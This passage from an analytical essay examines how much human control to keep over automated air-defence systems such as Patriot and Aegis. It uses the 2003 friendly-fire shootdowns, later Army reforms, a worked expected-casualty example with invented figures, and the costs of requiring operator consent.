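|---|---|---|
| Separate settings for missiles and aircraft | Automatic fire meant for missiles extends to aircraft | No help if the software calls an aircraft a missile |
| Narrower classification criteria | Aircraft meet the criteria for a missile | Unusual missiles no longer meet them |
| Consent for anything that might have a crew | A missile launches because nobody stopped it | Slower, and the crew may approve everything |
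| Independent identification | The crew takes a dead transponder for an enemy | Several sources may fail together |
| Reserved air corridors | Friendly aircraft fly where batteries expect attackers | Damaged aircraft stray and enemies may follow |
| Displays that show the underlying data | The crew sees a label without the evidence for it | Reading the data takes time |
| A usable veto | The operator spots the error too late | Less time for a second shot |

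Aegis crews can automate in smaller steps than Patriot crews can. They can switch on separate rules for sending IFF challenges, assigning identities and removing false tracks, according to Kahn and colleagues. A crew can therefore let the system challenge every aircraft in an area while still deciding each aircraft's identity itself. Aegis's automatic firing mode, Auto-Special, engages only threats that meet set parameters, although the anonymous online catalogue claimed that it engages every threat. But separate settings for aircraft and missiles would not have prevented either of the 2003 shootdowns, because Patriot reported a missile both times.

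Narrower criteria for identifying missiles might have saved the Tornado. Bode and Watts explain that designers program a range of possible targets because a system given too exact a description may ignore a missile that flies slightly slower than expected or comes from an unusual angle. Planners could narrow the range for one campaign, using what they know of the enemy's weapons. If the enemy fired a new type of missile, they could widen the range again, but the first such missile might get through.

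Independent identification is most useful when the sources do not share a weak point, as two Patriot radars may have shared one in 2003. Civil transponder codes and flight plans are useful checks, but a battery that receives both through the same data link will lose both if that link fails. The launcher that shot down MH17 seems to have had no such link. Bode and Watts cite experts who say that a Buk launcher working alone has no connection to civil air traffic control, and that the older versions were designed for a war with NATO, with little thought for airliners.

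The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Planners have to account for the batteries when they draw these corridors, which they had not done for the Tornado's route. A good corridor keeps friendly jets away from the batteries. It also gives the software better evidence, because Patriot checks whether a track complies with the airspace orders.

Better displays would help crews to question a label. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the US Navy ran a seven-year research project and changed parts of the Aegis display that had caused errors. A Patriot display could list the criteria a track had met. The crew tracking the Tornado might then have seen that the missing IFF reply had already counted toward its label.

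An operator can veto a launch only if the system reliably leaves time between its warning and firing. Bode and Watts say Patriot operators have only a few seconds. Engineers could lengthen that time by having the system announce a target immediately but wait to fire until the last moment when a single shot would still work.

### One track under three settings

Suppose a battery's radar picks up a fast, descending object that gives no IFF reply, and the software classifies it as an anti-radiation missile. It could also be a friendly jet with a dead transponder. The crew has 60 seconds to decide.

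On the automatic setting, the system fires as soon as the track meets its criteria, before anyone can react. If the crew has a veto, the system announces the target and fires 15 seconds later unless the crew stops it. If the system needs consent, it fires only when the crew approves, and the crew can use the full minute to decide. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that a well-trained crew recognises more friendly jets when it has longer to look, but also fails to fire at more missiles, through misjudgement or delay.

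| Setting | If it is a missile: chance that nobody fires | If it is a friendly jet: chance that the battery fires |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0% | 100% |
| Veto | 3% | 60% |
| Consent | 10% | 20% |

Assume also that every shot destroys its target, that a missile kills ten people if nobody fires at it, and that the jet carries two. If *p* is the probability that the track is a missile, the expected deaths are:

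- **Automatic:** 2(1 − *p*)
- **Veto:** 0.3*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*)
- **Consent:** *p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)

Consent leads to the fewest deaths when *p* is below about 53 per cent. The veto is best between 53 and 73 per cent, and automatic fire is best above that. In a month like the 2003 invasion, when Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces, consent would have been by far the safest setting for this kind of track. Automatic fire would be safest in closed airspace under heavy attack. If the aircraft carried 200 people instead of two, consent would be best until *p* passed about 99 per cent.

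These results depend on a crew that can assess the track. If the crew has learned to trust the screen and approves every shot, requiring consent saves no friendly jets, and late answers still let some missiles through. Requiring consent is then worse than automatic fire whenever there is any chance of a real missile. The rule is therefore worth having only if crews come close to meeting Bode and Watts's three conditions.

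### What changed after 2003

In October 2004, Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory reported on the Patriot shootdowns. They recommended that the Army reconsider the automation and the chain of command so that soldiers would make the final decision to fire, and that it develop more expert crews. A month later, the Defense Science Board called for a "man-in-the-loop" approach and for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Board also wanted the Pentagon to repair the Mode 4 IFF system, improve data sharing between air defence systems, and change Patriot's software and displays.

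The Army changed how crews consent to a shot. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby. When Weapon Safe is on, the system cannot fire until an operator explicitly agrees, so an order to ready the launchers should no longer amount to an order to fire.

The Army also tested a larger command post for Patriot battalions, the Fire Coordination Center, which resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Its supporters thought two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone. They still had to show that the larger team would identify aircraft more accurately, and quickly enough to stop a missile.

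By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added more oversight to the decision to fire, and the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. Instructors taught trainees how to query the system's classifications and used incidents like those of 2003 in their courses. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

Training improved less than this suggests, because the courses had not become much longer. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school had tried a more demanding method with soldiers from a Patriot unit, using expert instructors and practice designed to build judgement. The results were good, and units could then obtain the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the method itself, which Hawley's team considered the most important part.

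Later tests repeatedly showed the same weakness. The 2006 software test again produced simulated friendly fire, but its crews had not reached their training goals and the organisers rewrote events to suit the crews, so it was hard to tell faults in the system from gaps in the crews' skill. Army evaluators still concluded that the new software required more of operators than Army training prepared them for. Hawley writes that the request to release the software mostly ignored this conclusion.

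Armed Forces Journal reports that a few years later the Pentagon's director of testing, J. Michael Gilmore, reached the same conclusion about the most recent Patriot test, writing that the system needed operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". In 2017 Hawley said that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He did not say how often, and crews may have improved since then.

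Progress was slow partly for an administrative reason. If a test revealed a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it as a condition of release. But the Army's independent evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training.

Analysts also disagree about how far safeguards can help. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when the parts of a complex system interact in unexpected ways. If he is right, each new safeguard adds another part that can fail, as the standby order did. *Machine Failing* (2024), whose cases include the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot incidents, blames poor communication between the military's users and its software contractors. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system lost track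 of incoming missiles after running too long without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but had not made it a priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long.

The second explanation fits the Tornado better, because tests had already revealed the classification problem. The loss of the F/A-18, which resulted from a false track and an ambiguous order, looks more like one of Perrow's accidents, although a clearer order might have prevented it too.

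If the fault lies in development, early checks matter most. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, and proposes certifying systems before the government awards a contract. That argument is slightly overstated, because the Army added Weapon Safe to Patriot about two decades after the system entered service, though it took two shootdowns to prompt the change.

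### How the Army and Navy use similar machines

Kahn and colleagues found that the Army and Navy governed Patriot and Aegis very differently, although the two systems have similar capabilities. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On Aegis ships, the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, and they could do this by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. Navy training materials also warned crews that parts of the system could fail.

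Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army prefers to rely on the machine and the Navy on people, and conclude that neither preference prevents disasters. Army crews believed a wrong label, while the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data. They also state that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. However, Bode and Watts report that the Navy's investigators said Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type and left that to human judgement. The crew therefore ignored a correct height reading, but probably not a correct identification.

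The comparison rests on very few incidents, and the two services face different conditions. A cruiser has room for a large team, while a Patriot battery may have little help beyond its own small crew. The Navy's preference for people did not make it slower to fire. According to a 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, IFF equipment may be faulty and crews should get more units to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

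That instruction makes a broken transponder as dangerous as it was for the Tornado, even though a person makes the decision. Distrusting the machine protects a friendly pilot only if the crew treats missing information as a reason for doubt. A month after the CSET study appeared in November 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* trusted faulty IFF equipment and shot down a Navy jet, despite the Navy's supposed preference for human judgement.

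Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. This conflicts with Hawley's account, in which the system was in automatic mode. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the Army already had human consent for at least one of the shots, and that consent did not prevent it.

### What more control costs

Operators need time to consent to an engagement, and there must be enough of them to check every track. In the earlier example of eight subsonic missiles, operators had 65 seconds. If each check takes 20 seconds, one operator can complete three, so checking all eight tracks takes three operators. Three shifts a day would require nine, without allowing for illness or leave. The operators on duty would also have to divide the tracks so that no two checked the same one.

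Those operators would need years of practice. Hawley says it takes several years of full-time work just to become competent at such jobs, and the Army's personnel system tends to move people on before then. Keeping soldiers in the job longer could hurt their chances of promotion, because someone who spends six years at a Patriot console misses the varied experience that armies usually reward.

Giving operators more control would also let some attacks through. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged every ballistic missile they needed to stop, but on the invented figures above, crews that had to consent to every shot would miss about one in ten. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control even though it expected future wars to bring missile and aircraft attacks at the same time. Such raids would make it more important to tell jets from missiles, while leaving operators less time to do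 it.
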